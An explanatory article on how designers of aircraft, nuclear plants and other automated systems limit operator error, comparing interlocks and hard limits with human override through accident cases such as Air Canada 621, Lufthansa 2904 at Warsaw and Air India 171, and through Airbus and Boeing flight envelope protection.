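# Limiting the damage from operator error in automated control systems: restricting inputs versus allowing human override

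## Operator error and the two ways of limiting its damage

In an automated control system, such as an airliner, spacecraft, nuclear power station or chemical works, computers or simpler automatic devices run the machinery while people supervise. The people who give the commands, whether pilots, astronauts, ground controllers or plant technicians, are the operators. Occasionally an operator gives a command that damages or destroys the system. Designers limit that damage in two main ways. With input restriction, the system refuses, reduces, delays or questions a command that fails some test. With override, the operator can take precedence over the automation, or over a restriction, to correct what has gone wrong. Operators give disastrous and life-saving commands through the same switches and levers, so a device that stops the first kind may also stop the second.

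### Where commands enter the control loop

Engineers draw an automated system as a loop. A sensor measures the process, say the speed of a wheel. A controller works out a command from the measurement, an actuator such as a hydraulic valve carries it out, and the sensor measures the result. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of finding hazards, adds to the controller a process model, which is its current picture of the process, and a control algorithm, which turns that picture into commands. Human operators likewise have a mental model of the process and use procedures or rules of thumb to choose commands. They normally sit a level above the automatic controller, sending it commands and reading the feedback.

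The handbook's worked example is the wheel brakes of an airliner. The crew can arm automatic braking before landing, and a brake control unit then applies the brakes once switches in the landing gear detect the aircraft's weight. The crew can also press the pedals, and the unit converts their input into brake pressure. If the unit malfunctions, they can switch it off and brake by a path that bypasses it. An operator's command can therefore reach the actuator through the automation or around it. Restrictions usually sit on the path through the automation, where there is logic to test the command. The path around it is the simplest form of override, and it is available only if the designers included it.

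Whether a command is dangerous depends on when it is given. Braking is appropriate after landing but dangerous late in a takeoff, when the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the runway. Leveson and Thomas point out that no engineer would build in a command that was always harmful. A restriction can therefore seldom ban a command outright, and has to allow it in some conditions and block it in others, based only on sensor readings.

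### Slips, mistakes and broken rules

A slip is an error in which someone intends the right action but performs the wrong one. The Energy Institute's *Human error and non-compliance* (2011), a briefing note for industry, gives the example of an operator who means to close circuit breaker A but, working by feel without reading the label, closes the identical breaker B next to it.

Something similar happened in the control room of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on June 9, 1985. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) gives the sequence. The plant was running at 90 percent power when one of the two main pumps that feed water to its steam generators stopped. Thirty seconds later the reactor shut down automatically. Two steam valves then closed for no good reason, cutting off the steam that drove the second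 pump. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-50*, the reactor operator then pressed the wrong buttons on the steam and feedwater control system. Both backup pumps ran too fast and shut down automatically, and two valves would not reopen. No water was reaching the steam generators.

People also ended the emergency. Operators corrected the button error, and others went into the plant, opened the valves by hand, reset the backup pumps and started another pump that was not part of the safety equipment. The steam generators had almost boiled dry, but the plant reached a stable shutdown with no abnormal release of radioactivity and no major damage.

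In a mistake, by contrast, the operator does what he or she meant to do, but the intention is wrong. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve had stuck open and the staff did not know it. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, so they judged by the level in the pressurizer, a vessel connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. That level was high and rising, so they cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the pressurizer from filling completely. As a result, the water in the reactor vessel dropped and the core overheated, as the NRC explains in its account of the accident.

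The remaining kind is deliberate rule-breaking. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge cites no written rule against this, but the managers evidently did not want it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes most violations as well-meaning attempts to get the job done, often with badly designed equipment.

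Restrictions work best against slips. An operator who reaches for the wrong breaker does not want to close it, so blocking the command does no harm and lets the operator try again. Training helps much less. HSE warns that slips occur in well-practised tasks that people perform without concentrating, and that training cannot eliminate them.

Mistakes are harder to block, because a restriction stops a mistaken command only if a designer foresaw the mistake and the sensors can reveal it. At Three Mile Island, an interlock (a device that blocks a command unless stated conditions hold) would have allowed the harmful command if it had checked pressurizer level, the reading that misled the staff. An interlock that checked reactor pressure might have blocked the command, but only if a designer had foreseen that the level could be high while the pressure was falling. Mistaken operators also believe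 their command is right, so they have good reason to look for a way around the restriction.

A lock on the manual switch would have stopped Bainbridge's night shift from breaking the rule to stay in automatic, but it would also have locked out an operator who needed manual control because the automation had failed.

Restricting commands cannot prevent some errors because the operator gives no command, as when someone forgets a step, which the Energy Institute calls a lapse. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a safety engineering textbook, reports that most pilot errors in older cockpits were wrong actions, whereas studies of highly automated aircraft found mostly omissions, in which the automation did something the pilots had not asked for and they neither noticed nor stepped in. If that pattern holds in other industries, restrictions on commands address a smaller share of operator errors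 as automation grows.

### Four outcomes

A command is right or wrong for the situation, and the system accepts it or refuses it. That gives four outcomes.

| | System accepts | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Command is right** | The action works, and may save a system whose automation has failed | False block: the operator cannot do what the situation needs |
| **Command is wrong** | The error takes effect | The restriction stops the error |

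The recovery at Davis-Besse belongs in the upper left cell. The breakup of a commercial suborbital rocket on a test flight in 2014 belongs in the lower left. A crew member unlocked the rocket's feather, a mechanism that increases drag for re-entry, too early in the climb, and nothing in the design prevented this. Aerodynamic forces then deployed the feather and tore the craft apart, killing one of the two people aboard.

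Accidents also occur in the upper right cell. Thomas (2020) describes a Learjet 60 that was abandoning a takeoff in South Carolina in 2008. A tyre had exploded and damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the control logic classed the aircraft as airborne. When the pilots commanded reverse thrust to slow down, the logic, designed to prevent reverse thrust in flight, overrode the command and increased forward thrust instead. Thomas stresses that the accident had many causes, but also that the control system worked exactly as its designers intended.

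Tightening a restriction moves wrong commands from the left column to the right, along with some correct ones. Adding an override moves some of both kinds back. Suppose, for illustration, that operators give 1,000 commands in conditions where an interlock might act, and 10 of them are wrong. The interlock stops 9 of those 10 and also refuses 1 in every 100 of the correct commands. Suppose also that operators can override a refusal, and do so for nine-tenths of the blocked correct commands and a third of the blocked wrong ones.

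| Design | Wrong commands that take effect | Right commands that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No interlock | 10 | 0 |
| Interlock without override | 1 | about 10 |
| Interlock with override | 4 | about 1 |

An interlock that lets through 99 percent of correct commands still blocks slightly more correct commands than wrong ones, because correct commands are so much more common. The best row depends on how much harm a false block does compared with an error that gets through.

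Better information improves both columns because the logic then misclassifies fewer commands. A better choice of what to test can also improve both. Bainbridge advised designers to check the effects of an operator's actions rather than the actions themselves, except where a fixed sequence is essential. A check on effects does not depend on how the operator reaches a safe result, so it is less likely to block an unusual method that works.

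### The order of remedies

Refusing commands is one of several remedies for operator error. NASA requires the managers of its crewed programmes to analyse human error during design, and *Human Error Analysis for Human-Rated Space Systems*, by Hobbs, O'Hara and colleagues, summarises guidance on how to do it. According to the paper, designers typically try first to prevent the error. If they can't, they make it less likely and give people the means to notice it and recover. Limiting its effect comes last.

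Much of this can be done without refusing any commands. Hobbs and colleagues call a feature that provokes a particular error in a particular task an "error trap". Examples include two parts that look alike but work differently and are numbered NTS6132 and NTS1632, or a control that does not show that a command has gone through, so the operator sends it again. Renumbering the parts or adding a confirmation light makes wrong commands rarer, and an "undo" button lets the operator reverse a command. Unlike an interlock, which can block correct commands, these remedies block none.

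When an error has immediate consequences, as it did when the feather unlocked, a second person's check may not be feasible. Hobbs and colleagues also consider physical lockouts generally stronger than procedures and warnings, which depend on people complying with them. But they attach two conditions to adding safeguards. Safeguards should preserve what people contribute to the system, so automating the task is appropriate only in some cases. The team should also analyse the design again after adding a safeguard, because the safeguard can itself be a hazard. The method is qualitative and assigns no probabilities to errors, so it helps a team identify where it has a choice to make but doesn't measure which option is safer.

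### The case on each side

The argument for restriction starts from the premise that people make errors regularly enough for a designer to plan for them. For example, they confuse adjacent identical controls and skip steps when interrupted. HSE calls human failure "normal and predictable" and cautions companies against treating operators as superhuman, able to "intervene heroically in emergencies". The rocket company had apparently treated its crew in much the same way when it assumed that they would unlock the feather correctly every time.

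The argument for restricting inputs is strongest where no emergency could call for the forbidden action. Leveson cites the hundreds of hospital patients who died over several decades because tubes were misconnected, for instance when a feeding tube was joined to an intravenous line. Connectors of different shapes would make that error physically impossible. It is hard to think of a situation in which a nurse would need to make that connection, so there would be almost no false blocks.

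Most commands in a cockpit or control room are not like that, and the argument for override begins with them. The designer of an interlock has to predict, perhaps years in advance, when a command will be wrong. If the prediction fails, the designer's error replaces the operator's, and the designer is not there to correct it. Leveson favours designing errors out wherever that is practical, but warns in the same chapter that such measures must not stop people intervening when the design assumptions prove false. In the book's words, "Human error in one situation is human ingenuity in another". Operators are kept in these systems because they can depart from the plan, so a design that made mistaken plans impossible would also remove the reason for having an operator.

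Bainbridge thought designers' errors could be a major source of operating problems, but added that people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish because the figures were hard to interpret. The case for override therefore rests more on lessons from particular accidents than on rates of designer error.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) takes an uncompromising position in favor of override. Under the heading "Defer to People", it argues that users are responsible for what a system does and must therefore always be able to take full control of it. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people. The example only partly supports this position, because the automation was issuing harmful commands of its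 own, not refusing a pilot's command. A designer could consistently let pilots stop harmful automatic commands while still having the system refuse some of the pilots' commands. If operators will be blamed for what happens, fairness is a reason to give them control, but whether that control leads to fewer deaths is a separate question.

The answer depends a good deal on how well operators perform when they step in, and Bainbridge's paper is still the starting point on this question. Bainbridge argues that automation takes over the easy parts of the job and leaves people whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. They must then handle the hardest cases with less practice than before. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After long enough spent watching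 a screen, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators who only monitor also lose track of the plant's present state. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take control suddenly cannot do this. Watching is also a poor way to stay ready, since experiments on vigilance showed that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

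This weakens the case for both restriction and override, because automating a task does not remove the need for a capable person, and a manual switch is only as useful as its user is skilled. Bainbridge's recommendations depend on how quickly a failure develops. If it develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut the process down manually. To maintain manual skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, much as the night shift had already been doing.

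In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) describes two dangers, excessive automation and excessive human control. The 737 MAX is an example of excessive automation, because it had a system that depended on a single sensor and was not mentioned in the manual. Human control is excessive when a design lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple guard would have stopped. Shneiderman denies that reducing one danger must increase the other, and proposes that a good design can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. For example, a camera can focus automatically but let the user touch the screen to choose another focus point.

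That is a fair description of whole products, and it usefully corrects the idea that more automation always means less operator control. It is less helpful when the operator and the control logic disagree about a single command. One of Shneiderman's examples is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkiller by squeezing a trigger. An interlock typically blocks a further dose for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over a few hours. Shneiderman would add sensors, so that the dose suits the patient, and explanations, so that the patient understands the limit. Both should make disputes rarer. But the designer must still decide in advance whether the pump will deliver the drug when a patient in pain squeezes the trigger during the lockout.

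## Interlocks that refuse a command in the wrong conditions

An interlock is a test that must be passed before machinery carries out an operator's command. Its designer starts with a condition that should be true first, for example that an aircraft has landed. No instrument measures "landed" directly, so the designer chooses a sensor reading that normally goes with it, such as a compressed shock absorber in the landing gear. The machinery moves only if the operator gives the command while the sensor shows that reading.

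For an airliner's thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway, the test can be as short as this:

*reversers open = pilot pulls the reverse levers AND left shock absorber compressed AND right shock absorber compressed*

That line tests a reading, not whether the aircraft has landed, and the reading can be wrong in either direction. If it indicates a landing while the aircraft is still flying, the interlock lets a dangerous command through. A false block occurs when the aircraft is on the ground but the reading doesn't show it. This happened to the Learjet in South Carolina because its sensors were damaged, but it can also happen when all the sensors work. Two accidents with the same device, 23 years apart, went wrong in opposite directions, and neither aircraft had a prior fault.

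### Spoilers that could open in the air

The ground spoiler is a panel on top of the wing that rises after landing. It cuts the wing's lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can grip. If it rises just before landing, the aircraft drops.

On the Douglas DC-8, lifting the spoiler lever armed the spoilers to rise automatically when the wheels began to spin on the runway. Pulling the lever back raised them at once. The Canadian Board of Inquiry (1971) into the loss of Air Canada Flight 621 found that pulling the lever worked in the air as well as on the ground, as long as the landing gear was down. That condition is almost useless as a test of whether the aircraft has landed, because pilots lower the gear miles before the runway.

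Many Air Canada pilots did not know that the lever worked in flight. According to two manuals, one from the manufacturer and one from the airline, a mechanism prevented it. Captain L. B. Wyman learned otherwise in February 1969, when the lever moved back at high altitude over Jamaica and the aircraft began to sink faster. He told the airline's ground school, but its staff were still unaware of the danger in July 1970.

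The pilots argued about the automatic mode. Stray voltage had once raised the armed spoilers of another airline's DC-8 in flight at Bergen, Norway. The manufacturer changed the circuit, but some captains still thought it unsafe to fly the approach with the spoilers armed. Peter Hamilton, the captain of Flight 621, preferred to have the first officer pull the lever after touchdown. The first officer, Donald Rowland, wanted to follow the manual and arm the spoilers during the approach. As a compromise, Rowland would pull the lever on the ground when Hamilton was flying, and Hamilton would arm the spoilers just above the runway when Rowland was flying. Air Canada's director of flight standards had already rejected a proposal to arm them that late, arguing that an accidental deployment there could be even more disastrous.

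On July 5, 1970, Flight 621 was approaching Toronto with 109 people aboard. Hamilton was flying, but this time he agreed that Rowland would arm the spoilers just above the runway. At about 60 feet he gave the order. Rowland pulled the lever out of habit instead of lifting it.

The aircraft fell at up to 24 feet per second. Hamilton almost immediately applied full power and raised the nose, but the DC-8 still hit the runway at about 18 feet per second, far more than its landing gear could absorb. The impact tore off the outer right engine along with a piece of wing that formed the floor of a fuel tank. Unaware of this damage, the crew climbed away to circle for another landing. Three explosions broke up the right wing, and the aircraft crashed three minutes after touching the runway, killing everyone aboard.

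This was a slip, and it was easy to make because the lever took little force to pull. On older DC-8s, a pilot had to pull with 70 to 90 pounds of force to raise the spoilers fully in the air. Investigators tested aircraft of the newer series and found that 85 percent needed 45 pounds or less.

The Board presumed that the designers had let the lever work in flight as a backup, because they may have doubted the nose-wheel sensor on early DC-8s. Later DC-8s sensed the spin of the main wheels and had the nose-wheel sensor in reserve, so the Board saw little need for a manual control. It suggested that, if one was needed, the lever should work only once the wheels were spinning. But a lever that depends on the wheel sensor would be useless as a backup if that sensor failed.

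The Board recommended that new designs make it impossible to raise ground spoilers in flight, and that existing DC-8s at least have a gate, a stop that the pilot must clear with a separate movement. At first, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered only a warning placard in the cockpit and a new limitation in the flight manual (US Deadly Events, *Air Canada Flight 621 Plane Crash near Toronto, Canada*). According to Cardin's personal account of the crash, a physical lock came only after another DC-8 had a spoiler accident at New York's Kennedy airport in 1973.

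A placard is quick to fit and leaves the backup lever working, which is probably why it came first. It also corrected a false belief that came from the manuals. But Rowland never intended to raise the spoilers in the air, and a warning does little to prevent a movement made from habit.

### A landing that did not register

The Airbus A320 had the kind of lock that the Board wanted. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions that had to hold after the pilots selected each device:

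| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, each under a load of at least 6,300 kg; or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |

On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 approached Warsaw as a weather front crossed the airport. Warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right landing gear touched the wet runway 770 metres from its start. The left shock absorber did not compress enough to register until nine seconds later, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.

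During those nine seconds the pilots tried the brakes and selected full reverse thrust, but neither worked. When the left side registered, the spoilers rose and the reversers began to open. The wheel brakes, which depended on a separate test of wheel speed, took hold about four seconds later. The A320 left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people aboard died, a passenger and the captain in the right-hand seat.

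The interlock held the spoilers down because there was too little weight on the wheels, even though raising them would have added weight. When the crew selected full reverse, the aircraft was 1,112 metres along the runway and moving at 84 metres per second. It later slowed by an average of 2.1 metres per second every second. Had it started slowing at that rate without the delay, it would have stopped in about 1,700 metres, at roughly the end of the runway and short of the embankment.

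The investigators nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. They said the aircraft's design had affected the crew's actions, and found that the crew could not override the lockout in an emergency. They recommended that Airbus study a way to use spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the logic's conditions were not met.

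Airbus changed the test instead, still without adding a manual override. According to the Air Line Pilots Association's *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), the spoilers now rise slightly when only one side senses weight, which presses the aircraft down until the other side senses it too. Previously, the spoilers could not help press the aircraft down until both sides sensed weight. The change also limits the harm from a false reading in flight, since a single wrong signal can raise the spoilers only a little.

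The association, a pilots' union, wanted an override. It pointed out that on older airliners pilots could raise the spoilers by hand and override the block on reverse thrust if the ground sensor failed. It argued that a lockout may only replace the pilot's error with the designer's. The Warsaw accident supports that argument, but the Toronto accident is a serious problem for it, because the DC-8's lever gave pilots this kind of manual control and its misuse killed 109 people. Two accidents can't establish which design is safer over millions of landings, but they suggest that an override should require a movement pilots won't make out of habit.

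Interlocks that rely on ground sensing have continued to block valid commands. AIB Denmark's *Final Report A320 (CS-TNV), Copenhagen Denmark, 8 April 2022* (2024) describes an A320 that bounced several times on landing. After the reversers deployed, the captain decided to take off again. The engine software allowed a reverser to stow only with weight on the wheels, and the left landing gear was off the ground when the captain set the thrust, so the left reverser stayed open. The crew briefly lost full control and narrowly avoided leaving the runway before returning to land on one engine. It makes sense to stop a reverser from opening in the air, but that reasoning does not apply to closing one.

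### A control with a gate but no interlock

Nobody needs to unlock the feather early in the climb of SpaceShipTwo, the suborbital rocket that broke up in 2014, so an interlock that blocked the command then would have had little downside. An interlock on an engine's fuel cutoff would be riskier, because cutting off the fuel can be the right command at almost any point in a flight.

On a Boeing 787, each engine has a fuel control switch with two positions, RUN and CUTOFF. The pilot has to lift the switch over a stop to move it from one to the other. The stop guards against a knock or a snagged sleeve, but it isn't an interlock, because anyone who lifts and moves the switch can shut off the fuel just after takeoff as easily as at the terminal.

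Crews must be able to cut off an engine's fuel in flight if the engine catches fire. Airbus' *Flight Ops* also calls for crews to shut down an engine that is leaking fuel, so that a fire does not start. An interlock that accepted CUTOFF in flight only after a fire warning would refuse that command. It would also refuse to cut the fuel to a burning engine whose fire detector had failed. A narrower interlock could let the crew shut down one engine but not both. But if they shut down the healthy engine by mistake, they could not cut the fuel to the burning one until they had restarted the healthy one. Such cases are rare, but so are accidents in which both engines lose their fuel just after takeoff, and a designer would have to compare the two.

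On June 12, 2025, both engines of Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, lost their fuel supply seconds after takeoff from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) summarises the preliminary report that India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a month after the crash. The two fuel switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF one second apart, about three seconds after liftoff. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. Within 10 to 14 seconds both switches were back in RUN. The first engine showed signs of recovery and the second had begun to relight, but the aircraft had too little height and time.

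The preliminary report did not establish why the switches moved, but investigators did look at the gate. In 2018 the FAA had issued a bulletin after reports that Boeing 737 fuel switches had been installed with the locking feature disengaged, and it recommended inspections on other models too, including the 787. TRT World's *Investigation reveals Air India jet's engines lost fuel just before crashing* reports that Air India had not carried out the inspections because they were advisory. Ryan (2026) reports in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* that the airline inspected its fleet after the crash and found no problems with the locks.

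In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism from the crashed aircraft and were still examining the thrust control module (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). That finding covers only the lock and does not explain the switch movement. On November 18 the government said the investigation was in its final stage (NDTV Profit, *Air India Crash Probe Nears End*, 2026). At the start of December the final report had no publication date, so the preliminary report remains the latest official one.

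It does not rule out human action, mechanical failure or electronic malfunction, and each would require a different design change. For instance, a gate does not stop a person who lifts the switch, and an interlock on the switch might not protect against an electrical fault further along the circuit.

### Extra sensors, voting and emergency releases

A designer who keeps an interlock can add sensors to make it more reliable, but the effect depends on how the logic combines their readings. Suppose that each sensor wrongly reads "air" on one landing in 1,000 and "ground" on one approach in 1,000, and that the sensors fail independently.

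| Readings needed to permit the command | False blocks per million landings | Dangerous permissions per million approaches |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Both of two sensors | about 2,000 | 1 |
| Any two of three sensors | about 3 | about 3 |

If a "ground" reading from either of two sensors is enough to permit the command, a false block requires both sensors to be wrong on the same landing, which happens once in 1,000 × 1,000 landings. However, a false "ground" reading from either sensor in flight also permits the command. If both readings are required, one wrong sensor can block the command on landing, but both must be wrong to permit it in flight. A vote among three sensors makes both kinds of error rare, but the operator has to buy and maintain three sensors and can expect about three times as many sensor faults to repair as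 with one.

These figures hold only if the failures are independent, and at Warsaw the two spoiler tests did not fail independently. The A320's logic allowed the spoilers to deploy if either the shock absorbers were compressed or the wheels were spinning. Too little weight on the left landing gear kept its shock absorber extended and gave its wheels little grip to spin up on a wet runway, so one cause could make both tests fail.

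Voting would not have helped either, because three sensors on the left shock absorber would all have correctly shown that it was not compressed. Voting protects against a broken sensor, but correcting a badly chosen condition requires a different kind of measurement. The flight recorder at Warsaw shows that the A320's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read two feet or less throughout the nine-second delay. Height is also an imperfect test, since an altimeter cannot reliably distinguish wheels on the runway from wheels just above it. Spoilers that rose at that height would cause a hard landing, though probably one far less severe than the fall from 60 feet at Toronto.

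An emergency release lets the operator force through a command that the interlock has refused. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90 airliner has something similar for engine power. According to the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilot who pushes the throttles through a bar gets more than 30,000 pounds of thrust from engines normally rated at 25,000 or 28,000, and one who pulls the reverse lever past a stop gets full reverse power. Ground spoilers could work in a similar way. While the logic registered the aircraft as airborne, an ordinary pull would end at the stop, but a second, distinctly different movement would raise the spoilers anyway. That might well have kept Rowland from raising the spoilers, and it would have given the Lufthansa crew a way to raise theirs. Industrial plants have a slower equivalent, a bypass that staff need permission to use.

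A release lets some errors back in, and crews have to practise using it. It helps only if they realise an interlock is the problem. At Warsaw the pilots believed both sides of the landing gear were on the runway. When the brakes did not work, the pilot flying asked the other to help. To use a release, they would first have had to work out that the system had not registered the landing, while the aircraft was travelling about 84 metres down the runway every second. A light showing that the interlock was blocking the command would have saved some of that time.

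## Limits on how far a pilot's command can go

An interlock either accepts or refuses a command, but many of a pilot's commands vary in degree. A pilot who pulls back on the stick may want to raise the nose gently or as fast as possible, and usually only the most extreme commands are dangerous. A limit passes the command up to a set value and blocks or resists anything beyond it. The aircraft still does what the pilot wants, though perhaps less sharply.

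Flight envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it stays controllable and intact. It spread with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers read the pilot's stick and send electrical signals to the machinery that moves the control surfaces. Airbus built it into the A320 in 1988 as a set of hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the system is in its normal mode. Boeing gave its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, soft limits, which warn the pilot and make the controls heavier, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still exceed them.

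### What the stick commands

On older airliners the control column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. On a fly-by-wire Airbus the pilot uses a small sidestick to ask for a result, and the computer works out how far to move the elevators. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, describe the quantity that the pilot commands, known as C-star:

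C-star = Δn + (V₀ ÷ g) × q

Here n is the load factor, the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight, which is 1 in level flight. At 2.5, which pilots write as 2.5 g, everyone aboard feels two and a half times as heavy. Δn is n minus 1, q is the rate at which the nose rises in radians per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and V₀ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots.

When an aircraft at speed V pulls up from level flight, its pitch rate q equals g × Δn ÷ V, where Δn is the change in load factor, so the second term is Δn × V₀ ÷ V. The two terms are equal at 240 knots. Pitch rate counts for more below that speed, and load factor counts for more above it. Airbus uses a variant that adjusts the weighting with airspeed.

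A pull on the stick then goes through four steps:

1. The computer reads the stick's position as a demand. A centred stick means "keep the present path".
2. Sensors measure the load factor, pitch rate, airspeed, pitch, bank and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle of attack the wing stalls and loses lift.
3. The computer compares the demand with its limits. If the demand is too large, the computer substitutes the largest value it allows.
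4. It moves the elevators until the measurements match the permitted demand.

The Air Line Pilots Association lists the limits on the A330-200 in its normal mode:

| Quantity | Hard limit |
|---|---|
| Load factor | 2.5 g to −1 g with flaps up; 2 g to 0 g with flaps extended |
| Pitch | 30 degrees nose up to 15 degrees nose down |
| Bank | 67 degrees |
| Angle of attack | A fixed margin below the stall |
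| Speed | With the stick fully forward, speed settles 16 knots above the normal maximum, or Mach 0.04 above it at high altitude |

In a level turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. At the 67-degree bank limit it is about 2.6, so the bank limit is almost exactly the angle at which a level turn would reach the load limit. The maximum lift an aircraft can produce grows with the square of its speed. An aircraft flying at twice its stalling speed can briefly produce lift equal to four times its weight, but one approaching to land at 1.23 times its stalling speed can produce only about 1.5 times its weight. On approach, the pilot therefore reaches the angle-of-attack limit well before the load limit.

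Airbus had a technical reason for hard limits. A conventional aircraft tends to return to the speed for which the pilot has trimmed it. To fly slower, the pilot has to keep pulling, and that effort is a warning of low speed. C-star control removes this tendency. If the pilot lets go of the stick with too little thrust, the aircraft holds its path while its speed drifts down towards the stall. US rules require the pull force, so Airbus had to provide equivalent safety another way. According to Niedermeier and Lambregts, it did so with protections at the edges of the flight envelope.

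### How the 777 differs

Boeing kept the older behaviour by subtracting a term from C-star proportional to the difference between the aircraft's airspeed and a reference speed that the pilot sets with trim switches. If the aircraft slows below the reference speed, the nose drops unless the pilot holds it up. This let the 777 meet the existing rules on speed without hard limits.

As a 777 nears the edge of its envelope, the control column becomes harder to move. A mark on the pilot's display shows how far the nose can rise before a motor shakes the column to warn of a stall. A pilot who keeps pulling can stall the aircraft, and one who pulls hard enough at high speed can exceed 4 g in some conditions. The growing force is the pilot's only cue that the load has passed 2.5 g. A guarded switch on the overhead panel turns off the main flight computers and connects the controls directly to the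 control surfaces. Airbus pilots have no comparable approved way to remove their aircraft's limits, although these can stop working after several failures.

The common slogan that Boeing trusts pilots and Airbus trusts computers correctly describes the visible difference between the two but explains it badly. Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights*, a 2026 opinion article, uses a mild version, in which Boeing prefers "more empowered pilots".

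Airbus may have used hard limits partly because it had chosen a sidestick. The pilots' association mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the flight-research company Calspan, which suggested that increasing the force needed to move a stick works poorly as a warning when the stick has only a small range of movement. The association thought this may have left Airbus no choice but to use hard limits.

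Boeing has also imposed hard limits. The software on one type of 777-200 engine capped thrust at a level the airline had chosen, between about 74,000 and 84,000 pounds. Crews with the lower setting could not get more thrust, even in an emergency. A United Airlines test pilot simulated a takeoff into sudden, severe wind changes. The 777 lost an average of 380 feet with engines producing 74,000 pounds of thrust and 200 feet with engines producing 90,000. Airlines could not have selected 90,000 pounds, so the test overstates the effect of the cap, but it does show that the plane loses more altitude with less thrust.

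Hard limits restrict pilots but also let them pull the controls all the way back in an emergency without fear of stalling the aircraft or breaking it.

Neither design protects against a pilot who wants to crash. Mint published its article after the co-pilot of a flydubai flight to Tel Aviv attacked the captain in late September 2026. The aircraft plunged before passengers and crew subdued the co-pilot. Hard limits would block a violent manoeuvre, but they would allow a descent into the ground at 15 degrees nose down, because they restrict how the aircraft moves regardless of where it is heading.

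### The pilots' union flies both

In the late 1990s the Air Line Pilots Association compared the two designs in flight, using an emergency in which pilots need the aircraft's full performance. The emergency was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft towards the ground. A warning system sounds between 5 and 60 seconds before impact, and the crew must climb at once.

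The standard escape maneuver dated from aircraft with conventional controls. Pilots applied full thrust and raised the nose to 15 to 20 degrees at 3 degrees per second, slowly enough to avoid a stall or excessive load. Airbus told its customers to pull the stick all the way back instead. No US airline was following that advice, because none thought it prudent. The association wanted to know whether the old technique suited the new aircraft, and whether hard or soft limits worked better for the escape.

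Four airline pilots flew a 777-300 from Seattle, and three of them flew an A330-200 from Toulouse. Two of the four had backgrounds in military flight testing. None was qualified to fly either type, but all three who flew the A330 were qualified on the smaller A320, which has similar controls. They descended at 1,500 feet per minute, began each escape at a chosen height and measured how far the aircraft sank below that height before climbing back.

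| Aircraft and configuration | Pitch rate (degrees per second) | Load factor | Altitude lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing, 145 knots | 3.2 | 1.38 g | 75 ft | 7.8 s |
| A330, landing, full back stick | 6.0 | 1.44 g | 35 ft | 5.3 s |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | 3.2 | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
| A330, flaps up, full back stick | 5.5 | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
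| 777, landing, 150 knots | 4.0 | 1.6 g | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| 777, landing, faster pull | 7.6 | 1.7 g | 67 ft | 4.8 s |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 3.5 | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| 777, flaps up, faster pull | 6.0 | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s |

For the A330 in landing configuration, the association's text and graph give height losses of 75 and 35 feet, the figures used above, while its results table gives 82 and 52. Pulling fully back therefore reduced the loss by 30 to 40 feet, depending on which figures are right. The gap then widened quickly. By the time the gently flown A330 had climbed back to its starting height, the one pulled fully back was 115 feet higher. With flaps up, the difference was 172 feet.

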